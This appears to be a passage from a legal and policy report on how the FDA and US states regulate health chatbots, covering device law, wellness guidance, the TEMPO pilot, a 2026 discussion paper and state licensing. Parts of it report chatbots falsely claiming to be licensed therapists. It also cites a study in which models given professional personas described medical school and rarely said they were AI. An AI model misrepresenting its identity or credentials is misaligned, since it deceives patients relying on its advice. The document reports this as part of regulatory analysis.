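A chatbot for doctors could qualify if it explained its sources and reasoning well enough, but one for the public fails the last two conditions. The FDA concludes that software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device".

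The agency requires independent review because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions. The danger is presumably greater for patients, who often lack the training to recognise bad medical advice.

The FDA gives the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected exercise. It considers this software a device because the user is a patient and the decision is urgent. The example closely resembles the case of the man who asked a chatbot how much insulin to take, so a dispute between the FDA and the maker of a general chatbot would be over whether the maker intended it to calculate doses.

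### Wellness products and enforcement discretion

Congress separately excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a broader policy. The agency does not intend to examine whether a low-risk product is a device if its maker intends it only for wellness.

The policy depends heavily on what the maker claims. A company can advertise an app for relaxation, stress, sleep or concentration without mentioning a disease. It can also say that healthy choices "may help" people reduce their risk of certain chronic conditions or live well with them, if medical opinion generally accepts the connection. The maker of an app that tracks sleep and exercise could therefore claim that the tracking may help a user live well with anxiety, but not that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

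The policy's risk test suits physical devices better than chatbots. The test is whether a product pierces the skin, is implanted in the body, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could be dangerous without specific controls. The FDA could argue that software that talks to suicidal people also needs specific controls, but none of the policy's examples is a chatbot.

The FDA also uses enforcement discretion for some software that may well be a device but poses little risk. The FDA publishes a list of examples, several of which resemble things people ask chatbots to do:

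- list possible conditions from a checklist of common symptoms, and advise when to see a professional;
- recommend a type of health care facility after asking about symptoms;
- tell patients about interactions between their drugs;
- offer a "Skill of the Day" to help people with diagnosed depression or anxiety keep up their coping skills.

*Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply*, part of the FDA's online guide for software makers, gives a rough boundary for what the agency regulates. The FDA generally leaves alone software that helps patients manage a condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions".

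The FDA's examples mostly describe software with predictable output. In its 2024 paper, the agency considered what would happen if a company used generative AI to rebuild one of them, an app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs. The new version might invent an interaction or direct a patient to a different treatment. The agency warned that generative AI could add risk to a product it would otherwise consider low-risk, but it did not say it would start regulating such an app.

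A company that relies on this leniency has little security, because the FDA's guidance does not bind the agency or give anyone legal rights. The guidance also does not protect the company from a state medical board.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its decision support and wellness guidances on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 decision support guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back innovation.

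The FDA's main concession is that it will now leave alone software that gives a doctor a single recommendation instead of several options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Those conditions still require the user to be a health professional, so the change does not cover chatbots that advise patients.

The wellness revision mostly concerns wearables. For example, the FDA may now treat a wristband that estimates blood pressure as a wellness product if it does not pierce the skin, its maker has validated the readings, and nobody markets it for medical use. Covington expects this to help some sensor products but warns of new ambiguities (*FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products*, 2026).

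The FDA's new text on sensors contains an ambiguity that could affect chatbots. It excludes products whose advertising, interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases, or treatment guidance meant to direct medical management. Read literally, that would exclude any assistant that discusses diabetes. But elsewhere in the document the agency lets wellness companies mention diabetes, so it probably did not intend the exclusion to be that broad.

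Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA also withdrew a guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026) says that the updates add some flexibility but are not wholesale revisions. Honigman's view is more accurate for patient-facing chatbots, because neither updated guidance mentions them and a company selling one had much the same obligations, and much the same doubts about those obligations, as in 2025.

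### What the FDA asked its advisers

The FDA had meanwhile been asking outside experts how to regulate generative AI. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, to discuss generative AI in medical devices generally. The FDA put questions to it on three subjects:

- **Before sale:** what a company should tell the FDA about a product when the underlying model will change and little information may exist about its training data.
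- **Risk:** what new uses generative AI makes possible, and what controls they need.
- **After sale:** how to monitor a product's accuracy, including one that sends queries to a consumer AI service that is not itself a device.

The question about consumer AI services matters for many health chatbots, which may run on another company's general-purpose model. The FDA acknowledged that nobody could test every possible input before sale, and that monitoring after sale would therefore be especially important.

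The committee's second meeting, on 6 November 2025, dealt with mental health. The minutes, FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), record that the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available generative AI tools from the discussion. The committee was therefore not advising on products such as ChatGPT or Character.AI, though several speakers mentioned them.

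FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical prescription app that the committee considered. The app, built on a language model, would talk like a human therapist and treat major depression in adults who are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software.

Committee members thought such an app could give more people earlier access to help, especially in rural areas, but they worried about missed signs of self-harm, invented advice, overuse, and changes in the model's behaviour over time. They wanted a health professional to evaluate each patient first, and suggested an emergency help button in the app.

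The committee also preferred stronger comparisons than the waiting lists used in many studies of mental health apps. An app can look effective in those studies simply because the people on the waiting list received nothing. The committee wanted companies to measure how well patients function in daily life as well as their symptoms, and to report how often the software missed a dangerous situation.

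The FDA then asked about versions of the app with less medical supervision, and about younger users. The minutes record increasing concern:

| Proposed change | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Sale without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression | Conceivable for mild cases, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Diagnosis and treatment of depression without a clinician | Substantially riskier, because the software must rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts |
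| Diagnosis and treatment of several conditions without a clinician | The highest risk of the three |
| Use by people aged 21 or under | Much stronger evidence and continuous clinician oversight for prescribed use, and strong discomfort with any unsupervised use |

Like the version that worried the committee most, a general assistant is available to anyone without a prescription or a diagnosis, and it will discuss almost any mental health problem. The main legal difference is that its maker doesn't claim it diagnoses or treats anything.

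Members of the public challenged that distinction. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and a colleague told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Pennsylvania sued over the same behaviour about six months later. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, argued that separating wellness tools from medical devices is a mistake because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that existing rules already deal with the main risks.

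### The TEMPO pilot

In 2026 the FDA began a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), which lets selected companies offer a device before the agency has authorised it. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, participants collect data on how patients fare and report it to the agency, which expects them to use it to apply for authorisation. The FDA may also excuse them from rules on informed consent and ethical review of research.

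The pilot covers conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety, and the FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Their devices must support clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The leniency applies only to care under ACCESS, an experimental payment model from the government's Medicare and Medicaid innovation centre, so a company cannot use it to sell an AI therapist to the general public.

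On 22 July, the FDA announced the glucose-sensor company Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026). MedTech Dive reports that Limbic, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, is also taking part. The FDA cautions that it has not evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for the uses under study.

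TEMPO resembles Utah's sandbox, except that the FDA requires clinician supervision throughout.

Only products that meet the device definition are eligible for the pilot, so by admitting Limbic the FDA has treated AI talk therapy for a mental disorder as a device. A company that sold the same therapy directly to the public would find it hard to argue that conversation is outside the FDA's authority.

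### The record on enforcement and authorisation

The FDA is not known to have taken enforcement action against the maker of a patient-facing medical chatbot in this period. Becker had seen none by 20 May 2026, and Cooley also refers to an absence of enforcement. Both firms advise companies on FDA matters and would have had good reason to mention a warning letter.

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that use generative AI. That statement is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's insulin app, in which a language model talks to patients.

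The explanation may be the agency's 2024 definition, which requires generative AI to be "integral" to a device's output or functionality. The FDA may have decided that UpDoc's language model was not integral, because it does not choose the dose. Either way, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot that uses a language model to make medical judgments for patients.

At the November 2025 meeting, FDA staff described mental health software the agency had already authorised to help clinicians assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and diagnose autism. None of these products used generative AI.

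### Three products under the rules

The table applies these rules to Emilie, to a general assistant with a health feature such as ChatGPT Health, and to an app whose maker sells it as a treatment for depression.

| | Emilie | General assistant with a health feature | App sold to treat depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose | Disputed, because the company sells entertainment | Disputed, because the company disclaims diagnosis and treatment | Yes, by the maker's own claim |
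| Decision support exemption | No, because the user is not a professional | No, when it advises patients | No, when it advises patients |
| General wellness policy | Not for assessing depression | Only for questions such as how to sleep better | No |
| Enforcement discretion | Unlikely for a psychiatric assessment | Plausible for symptom lists, unlikely for treatment advice | Possible for simple coping exercises, unlikely for therapy |
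| Likely status | A device only if the FDA can prove intent | Some uses probably make it a device | A device |

Emilie would be the hardest case for the FDA. A user apparently wrote the character's profile, so the agency would have to prove the company's own intent. It could point to the site's design, which let anyone search for "psychiatry" and start a consultation, and to the company's knowledge of such characters after Pennsylvania sued.

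The FDA could regulate only part of the general assistant, because under its policy for products with several functions it reviews only the functions that are devices. This partly answers the worry that Martin and Peile's argument about ChatGPT Health would make every chatbot a device. However, the policy works best when functions are separate, and a single model may answer questions about recipes, test results and insulin. A company could make the separation clearer by stopping its assistant from recommending doses.

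The depression app is easy to classify, but it shows the main weakness of relying on makers' claims. A company that offers to treat depression needs clinical trials and FDA authorisation, or a place in TEMPO, but a competitor could sell a very similar chatbot for "stress" without attracting the agency's attention. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because companies do not want to be the first to test the rules.

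### The case for restraint, and Congress's instructions

People who favour restraint often cite innovation first. At the 2025 meeting, the head of a small software company complained about the cost of getting digital health products to market and asked the FDA for faster, more predictable procedures. The Trump administration has also called for faster adoption of AI and fewer rules.

A second argument is that a rule that removed chatbots might leave people who need help with nothing. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* cites an FDA report that nearly 58 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness. Many of them cannot find or afford a therapist.

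Some evidence suggests that AI therapy can help such people. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about a randomised trial in which his team's chatbot, Therabot, substantially reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But experts had written its training material, and staff monitored every message during the trial. Earlier versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts had given unsafe or ineffective replies. The trial therefore supports purpose-built products with safeguards more than it supports leaving general assistants unregulated.

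Limited staff is another plausible reason for the FDA's inaction. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep track of devices that change often. A shortage of reviewers would explain why the FDA has not examined every health chatbot. It is a weaker excuse for not publishing a short statement on when a chatbot becomes a device, which would take far fewer people.

Free speech could be another reason, although the FDA does not cite it in either January guidance. After the rulings in *Chiles* and *MacDonald*, a company could argue that requiring permission before its chatbot gives medical advice restricts speech. That argument would be stronger for general information about depression than for an insulin dose calculator, a kind of software the FDA already regulates.

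Robertson replies to all these arguments that Congress gave the FDA this job. The Cures Act supports him on the agency's authority, because when Congress considered software that gives medical advice in 2016, it exempted only some of the software that advises professionals.

However, the same law states that it does not limit the FDA's enforcement discretion over any device. Congress therefore gave the agency authority over patient-facing software without requiring it to act against every product. Critics have a stronger complaint about the FDA's silence on general-purpose chatbots. The agency has published its decision to leave symptom checkers alone, explaining that they pose a lower risk, but it has published no comparable decision for general-purpose chatbots. Companies and patients therefore cannot tell whether the agency considers these chatbots safe enough, considers them outside its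 authority, or has not decided.

### Whether "inaction" is accurate

"Inaction" fairly describes the FDA's enforcement against consumer chatbots up to mid-2026, but not its work on medical AI as a whole. The agency cleared UpDoc, consulted its advisers twice, revised two guidances and started TEMPO. This work mainly concerned companies that accepted they were selling a medical device, or software for professionals. Companies that denied their products had a medical purpose heard almost nothing from the FDA, even when millions of people used those products for medical advice.

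The FDA can look beyond a maker's denials to its product's design and known uses. MedTech Dive's description of commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview therefore fits the agency's practice but understates its legal authority. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, and it plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices. The department's spokesperson did not explicitly answer when MedTech Dive asked whether the FDA was working on a specific policy for generative AI in mental health.

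## The FDA's August 2026 proposal to assess AI as doctors are assessed

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering testing these devices roughly the way doctors are tested, with an exam, then observed practice, then regular checks. States have traditionally decided who is fit to practise medicine, so the idea could bring the FDA into an area they regulate.

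FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. On its web page for the paper, the agency says the paper is not draft or final guidance and is not meant to change policy. The agency also leaves open whether its existing legal powers would cover the approach. It asked for comments by 19 October, under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The fullest summary is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions. According to that summary, the paper has 30 pages and 26 questions.

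### Rating a chatbot's risk

The FDA would rate each function of a device on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts. Software at the lowest level gives information, such as a risk score for future heart disease, without directing anyone to act. Software at the next level directs someone to act, at the third it acts under a professional's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone. The other scale measures how much harm a wrong answer could cause if someone relied on it.

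*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, explains that an answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA would also consider how a conversation might realistically develop, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions.

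Among the agency's examples, according to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin ranks high, although the software only provides information in both cases. The placements in the table are inferences from these examples, not the FDA's own.

| Chatbot | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant asked how much insulin to take tonight | Directs action | Severe |
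| Doctronic's renewal service in Utah | Acts under supervision at first, then mostly alone | Limited for an allergy tablet, severe for a blood thinner |
| Emilie, if it were a device | Moves from information towards direction when it offers an assessment | Severe if it misses suicidal thoughts |

Doctronic's service has no single position on the grid because its risk depends on the drug and the phase of the trial. Utah partly addresses this by requiring each group of drugs to complete the first phase separately.

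*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, a standard under which device makers already assess the probability and severity of harm. The FDA has not explained how positions on the grid would correspond to its three existing device classes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A company can therefore estimate how risky the agency would consider its chatbot, but not which review it would face.

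### An exam, then observed practice

Ordinary software testing checks whether a known set of inputs produces the expected outputs. This does not suit a chatbot because, as the FDA acknowledged in 2024, nobody can test every question a user might ask. Medical schools can't test students on everything a doctor needs to know either, so they test a sample of it.

The exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would take place without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, from which a company would choose according to its device's purpose and risk:

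- **Safety:** whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended role when users try to manipulate it, and admits uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** whether it knows current guidelines, asks the right follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly and communicates clearly.
- **Generalizability:** whether it stays reliable when users reword a question or talk for a long time, and works equally well for different groups of people.
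- **Agentic skills:** whether a system that carries out tasks plans them safely and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

Excessive caution could also count against a device. One that sends every patient to an emergency department or refuses reasonable questions would fail.

The company would have to test the finished product, not just the underlying model, and set the pass marks in advance. Experts independent of both the company and the model's developer would judge the answers. A language model could serve as an expert if it met the same standard of independence. The FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could maintain the test data and run parts of the assessment, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes.

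The second stage, clinical confirmation, would test the device in more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. Run the device on past patients' real information.
2. Run it alongside real care while hiding its output from those providing the care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Let it interview actors trained to play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
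5. Conduct a prospective clinical study, which not every device would need.

The actors could fix a weakness in Utah's evidence on Doctronic, where the reviewers saw only the information the AI had gathered. An actor could play a patient with a stomach ulcer and mention it only if asked, so the testers would know whether the AI had missed it.

The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). This is a sensible starting point for patients who would otherwise see an ordinary doctor, but a chatbot could match the median doctor overall and still occasionally make errors that no doctor would make. It could also repeat one error across millions of users, whereas a doctor's repeated error affects only that doctor's patients.

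The comparison with doctors has other limits. A model may have seen a public exam's questions during training, a problem the FDA acknowledges. Lenz points out that the two stages are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, and doubts that new names will help. She also notes that a company would have to define good performance before setting a pass mark, and that the FDA does not discuss how to do this for a product whose answers vary.

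### Monitoring, and the models underneath

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company might repeat the exam periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of conversations, or look for signs that the device's performance is getting worse.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade and considers it the paper's most important idea. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of people, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of such a study can bankrupt a company before it earns any revenue. Both points are reasonable, but the second describes a benefit to companies, and patients would bear more of the risk until monitoring detected a problem. Reviewing transcripts would also miss any harm that a user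 never reports.

Lenz doubts the agency will make the trade. Existing guidance already lets it authorise some devices before every question is answered and collect the remaining data later, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, while the testing before sale appears to fit existing processes.

Another difficulty is that many health chatbots run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can change. The FDA proposes letting model developers voluntarily file confidential information with it, such as where their training data came from and how the model fails on medical questions. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this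 to a gel capsule maker giving the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that use the capsule.

Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for the finished product. The FDA asks how to make the files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that says its assistant is not for medical use may have another reason not to file, because a file on medical failures would show that it knew about medical uses.

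### Chatbots that disclaim medical use

The paper applies only to software that already meets the legal definition of a device. The FDA writes that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Covington notes that the agency mentions health uses of generative AI that may fall outside its oversight but does not explain which ones do. The paper therefore leaves open whether device law covers ChatGPT or Character.AI.

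The proposal's reasoning could still make disclaimers harder to rely on. The FDA's remark about "talk to your doctor" concerns how risky a device is, not whether a product is a device. But the principle of judging an answer by what it leads someone to do applies just as naturally to OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis. Hall Render advises companies deciding whether they have a device to consider realistic outputs and conversations, as well as their own claims.

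Role-play chatbots fit the proposal badly. A competence test measures how well a product serves its intended use, and Character Technologies says Emilie is for entertainment. A character that convincingly plays a psychiatrist would pass a test of entertainment, even though its answers might fail every clinical test.

Becker's description of the FDA as "on the sidelines" is now too broad. The agency has explained how it might judge a chatbot that tells a patient how much insulin to take, and has invited the public to criticise its method. But the description still fits the FDA's treatment of companies that deny selling a device, because the paper adds no duty or threat of enforcement for them.

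Formal rules may take a long time. Covington says many companies had expected draft guidance. It notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years after that. In the meantime, the FDA set policy through individual decisions. Its first authorisation of a patient-facing medical chatbot could likewise show companies what it expects before it issues any guidance.

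### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The FDA is considering treating patient-facing functions as riskier than doctor-facing ones because patients are less able to recognise a bad answer. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales but objects to presuming that patient-facing functions are riskier. It argues that a tool offering information for a future appointment is much safer than one recommending an immediate change in medication, and that the FDA should consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone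 acts on it. This is a fair point about some products, but consumer chatbots usually have no such reviewer, so the Chamber's test would often rank them as high risk.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it could imply that a system has broad, humanlike ability. It would prefer the FDA to evaluate specific tasks, which would also reduce the risk that a company advertises passing a narrow test as proof that its chatbot is as good as a doctor.

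Health care providers are more concerned about responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for safety and performance because, the groups argue, those companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Doctors have an interest in that outcome, but a hospital usually knows little about how a vendor trained its model, and when a chatbot advises patients directly, there may be no doctor to blame. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight, which is close to what the FDA proposes.

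A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the paper would help the agency develop guidance. In early November, Reuter said the FDA still planned to develop a policy on generative AI devices.

### Whether the FDA would be licensing doctors

Some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job and worry about confusion between regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The concern is understandable because Lenz lists licensure, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation among the models for the FDA's approach, and state boards are central to all three in medicine. The proposed comparison with the "standard of care" also borrows a concept from state malpractice law.

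However, a device authorisation is much narrower than a medical licence. A licensed physician may treat almost any condition, but a chatbot that the FDA authorised to adjust insulin would not be authorised to diagnose a rash. Passing an FDA exam also would not subject the chatbot to a licence holder's duty of confidentiality or to discipline by a medical board.

The agency has also judged software on medical tasks before. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a specialist interpreting them, and no state is known to have accused its maker of practising medicine. But clinics use IDx-DR, so a licensed professional is still responsible for the patient. A chatbot that treats people at home would test the boundary between FDA regulation and state medical licensing much more directly.

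The two systems could also work together, as they would under the AI licence that Utah's officials have floated.

### How device pre-emption depends on the route to market

The FDA's decisions can displace some state law. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360k, a state may not impose a requirement on a device that differs from or adds to a federal requirement for it, if the state's requirement relates to the device's safety or effectiveness or to another matter that the federal one covers. The Supreme Court has held that duties that patients enforce by suing for damages can count as state requirements. How much state law is displaced depends largely on how the device reached the market.

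| Route | What the FDA has decided | Likely effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to an existing one | Little. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient could sue over a failed pacemaker lead |
| De Novo classification | A new type of device can be sold, usually under controls written for that type | Some, where a state rule differs from one of those controls |
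| Premarket approval | This particular device is safe and effective enough to sell | Strong. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), federal law blocked a patient's claims over a burst catheter |
| Enforcement discretion, or TEMPO before authorisation | Nothing yet about safety or effectiveness | Probably none, because there is no specific federal requirement to conflict with |

The difference reflects how closely the agency examines a product. The Supreme Court noted in *Lohr* that an average 510(k) review took about 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for premarket approval. Even when a device has premarket approval, a patient can sue for breach of a state duty that matches a federal one.

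The competency proposal could affect pre-emption in two ways. If the FDA wrote specific benchmarks into the controls for a new type of chatbot, those would be federal requirements, and a state that set a different exam might lose in court. But if the agency accepted more uncertainty before a chatbot was sold, injured patients would have a stronger argument that it had not settled whether the chatbot was safe.

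### Whether a state could still sue over an authorised chatbot

A state could almost certainly act against an authorised chatbot that claimed to hold a medical licence. Federal law already prohibits false or misleading labelling of devices, so a state ban on false credentials would probably not conflict with it. Also, none of the ten benchmarking elements specifically tests whether a chatbot invents a licence.

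The outcome of a claim that the chatbot's advice was unlicensed practice would be harder to predict. The state's best argument rests on an FDA regulation, 21 CFR 808.1, which provides that section 360k does not preempt state licensing of medicine and related professions or, generally, laws that are not limited to devices. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act seems to fit both categories. Nevada's AI-specific law on mental health care is more vulnerable to preemption.

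The company would reply that the regulation was written for people who use or sell devices, not for a device that does a professional's work. It could argue that a state overrules the FDA on safety if it forbids software to give the advice the agency authorised it to give. That argument is untested, but it would be fairly strong after premarket approval and weak after 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court declined to rely on the regulation's provision about general laws, so a court might give the licensing provision little weight too.

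A company might also argue that a state ban frustrates the purpose of federal law, regardless of what section 360k covers. Courts have ruled both ways on state restrictions of approved drugs. In 2014 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the state's ban on Zohydro, an opioid that the FDA had approved. In 2025 a federal appeals court let West Virginia apply its abortion ban to mifepristone, another approved drug. A state could present a licensing law as a rule about who may provide care, much as West Virginia presented its law as a rule about abortion rather than the drug.

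All these defences require that the FDA has imposed requirements on the particular device. UpDoc could try them, but its 510(k) clearance would help little. It is also less likely to face an unlicensed-practice claim, because it relies on a clinician's settings. Character Technologies could not easily use these defences, because it maintains that Emilie is entertainment. A company that keeps its chatbot outside device law avoids FDA review but loses the strongest federal defence against a state medical board.

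## What a company deploying a health chatbot has to decide

The cases and statutes leave a company with several practical choices, as an invented company called Fernwell illustrates. Fernwell plans to offer a chatbot called Robin that asks people about their mood and symptoms and suggests what to do next. It rents the language model from a larger developer and wants to serve adults in four states. Pennsylvania would apply its old practice act. California adds a ban on AI systems that use false medical titles, Illinois bans AI therapy not conducted by a licensed professional, and Utah allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions.

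Cooley advises companies to map the laws of every state they operate in before launching health features, then build to either the strictest state's standard or an emerging national one. For Fernwell, the strictest state is probably Illinois. A single product built for Illinois would be simple to maintain, but it would deny people in Utah conversations that Utah permits. Separate versions would avoid that, but only if Fernwell could reliably tell which state each user was in. A national standard may take a while, because the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a workgroup to draft model guidelines on AI in medical practice only in May 2026.

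### Entertainment, wellness or medicine

Fernwell has to decide what to tell the public Robin is for, and the answer affects federal and state regulators differently.

| How Fernwell describes Robin | Effect on device status | Effect on a licensing case |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | May help, but is hard to believe of a product that asks about symptoms | Supports an argument that nobody would take its claims seriously |
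| Wellness | Helps if Robin keeps to subjects such as stress and sleep | Little, if Robin assesses users or claims credentials |
| Medical | Makes Robin a device, so Fernwell needs a route through the FDA | None by itself, because FDA authorisation is not a medical licence |

Describing a chatbot as a wellness product is tempting because it may keep the FDA away, but it may still leave the company facing state regulators. The company's own claims help decide whether the chatbot counts as a medical device, while a licensing board starts from the conversation. If Robin tells a woman in Pittsburgh that she probably has major depression and should ask for a particular drug, Pennsylvania's board can quote that reply however Fernwell advertises Robin. Law360 notes that courts have barely begun to decide whether such chatbots are medical devices or "wellness" products, which may escape strict federal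 scrutiny but fall under state practice laws.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* recommends examining marketing, user experience and outputs together for any suggestion of clinical authority or therapeutic support. The firm adds that a chatbot that simulates a humanlike relationship may also fall under state laws on companion chatbots. Those laws might cover Robin if it remembers users' troubles and checks on them every evening.

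Fernwell also cannot plausibly claim surprise if people ask Robin for medical help. TechTarget cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, in which about a third of adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. The product Fernwell plans, which assesses symptoms under a wellness label, is the hardest to defend. Its most defensible options are probably a narrow wellness product, with a mood diary and coping exercises, or a medical product that it takes to the FDA.

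### Names, titles and personas

Fernwell's designers might suggest calling the chatbot "Dr Robin" and giving it a white coat. California's law gives the company a clear reason to refuse, and Alston & Bird expect regulators elsewhere to scrutinise names, avatars and biographies that imply credentials. Troutman advises companies to design the user experience and technical controls so that a tool doesn't act as a licensed clinician or appear to be one.

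Developers often begin the instructions that users never see by assigning the model a role, such as an experienced psychiatrist, in the hope of better answers. This can also make the model less likely to say that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 open-weight models either neutral instructions or one of four professional roles, then asked each model how it had acquired its knowledge and what its limits were. With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of replies. With a professional role, they did so in 36.2%, and in only 24% when the role was neurosurgeon. Some described medical school and surgical residencies.

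In a second experiment with the neurosurgeon role, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate of acknowledgment from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

These figures do not measure false licence claims. A reply that doesn't mention being an AI may not claim a licence either, and Diep never directly asked the model whether it was human or licensed. Each role also had only one wording, and Fernwell's supplier may use a different kind of model. Still, the experiment suggests that Fernwell can take a simple precaution by describing the tone it wants from Robin without giving Robin a human career. Adding the sentence about honesty is also worthwhile, although a third of replies still didn't mention being an AI when it was included.

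### How individual the advice may be

The company could limit Robin to giving everyone the same sleep tips, let it ask about symptoms and list possible explanations, or let it tell a user what she has and what to take. The law firm Cooley distinguishes educational or general wellness information from anything that resembles clinical advice requiring a licence. It considers stress-management tips safer than asking about symptoms, offering a diagnosis or recommending treatment.

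Robin asks about symptoms, so its basic design already crosses Cooley's line. The FDA currently chooses not to regulate some symptom checkers, but that choice does not bind a state board. In Illinois, Fernwell would also have to consider whether a conversation meant to "improve" someone's mental health counts as therapy, even if Robin never names a disorder.

Cooley recommends enforcing the boundary through content moderation and limits on the model. Fernwell could run a second program that checks each draft reply for a diagnosis, a drug or a dose, and replaces any reply that contains one. This program would sometimes miss a diagnosis phrased as a question or block a harmless sentence about a drug the user already takes.

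Making Robin's answers too general could be unsafe. Someone who mentions chest pain needs to hear that it could be an emergency, and telling them so is individual advice in the ordinary sense. Fernwell could reasonably let Robin be specific about how urgently to seek care while keeping it general about causes and treatment. This would not remove the licensing risk entirely, but a regulator would have trouble justifying a lawsuit over advice to call an ambulance.

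In Utah, Fernwell could instead ask for a waiver. Cooley cites the state's agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, as an alternative to enforcement. A similar agreement might let Robin do more in Utah, but it would not bind the other three states or the FDA. Fernwell's application would also be a written record that the company thought its product might need a waiver.

### Characters that users make

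Fernwell's marketing team wants users to rename Robin and write it a personality. The company could forbid this, allow it with controls, or rely on users to follow its terms of service. The last option is hard to recommend after Pennsylvania's lawsuit. Health Law Advisor describes the state as trying to stop Character Technologies from providing any characters that purport to be health professionals, and the state did not sue the person who wrote Emilie's profile.

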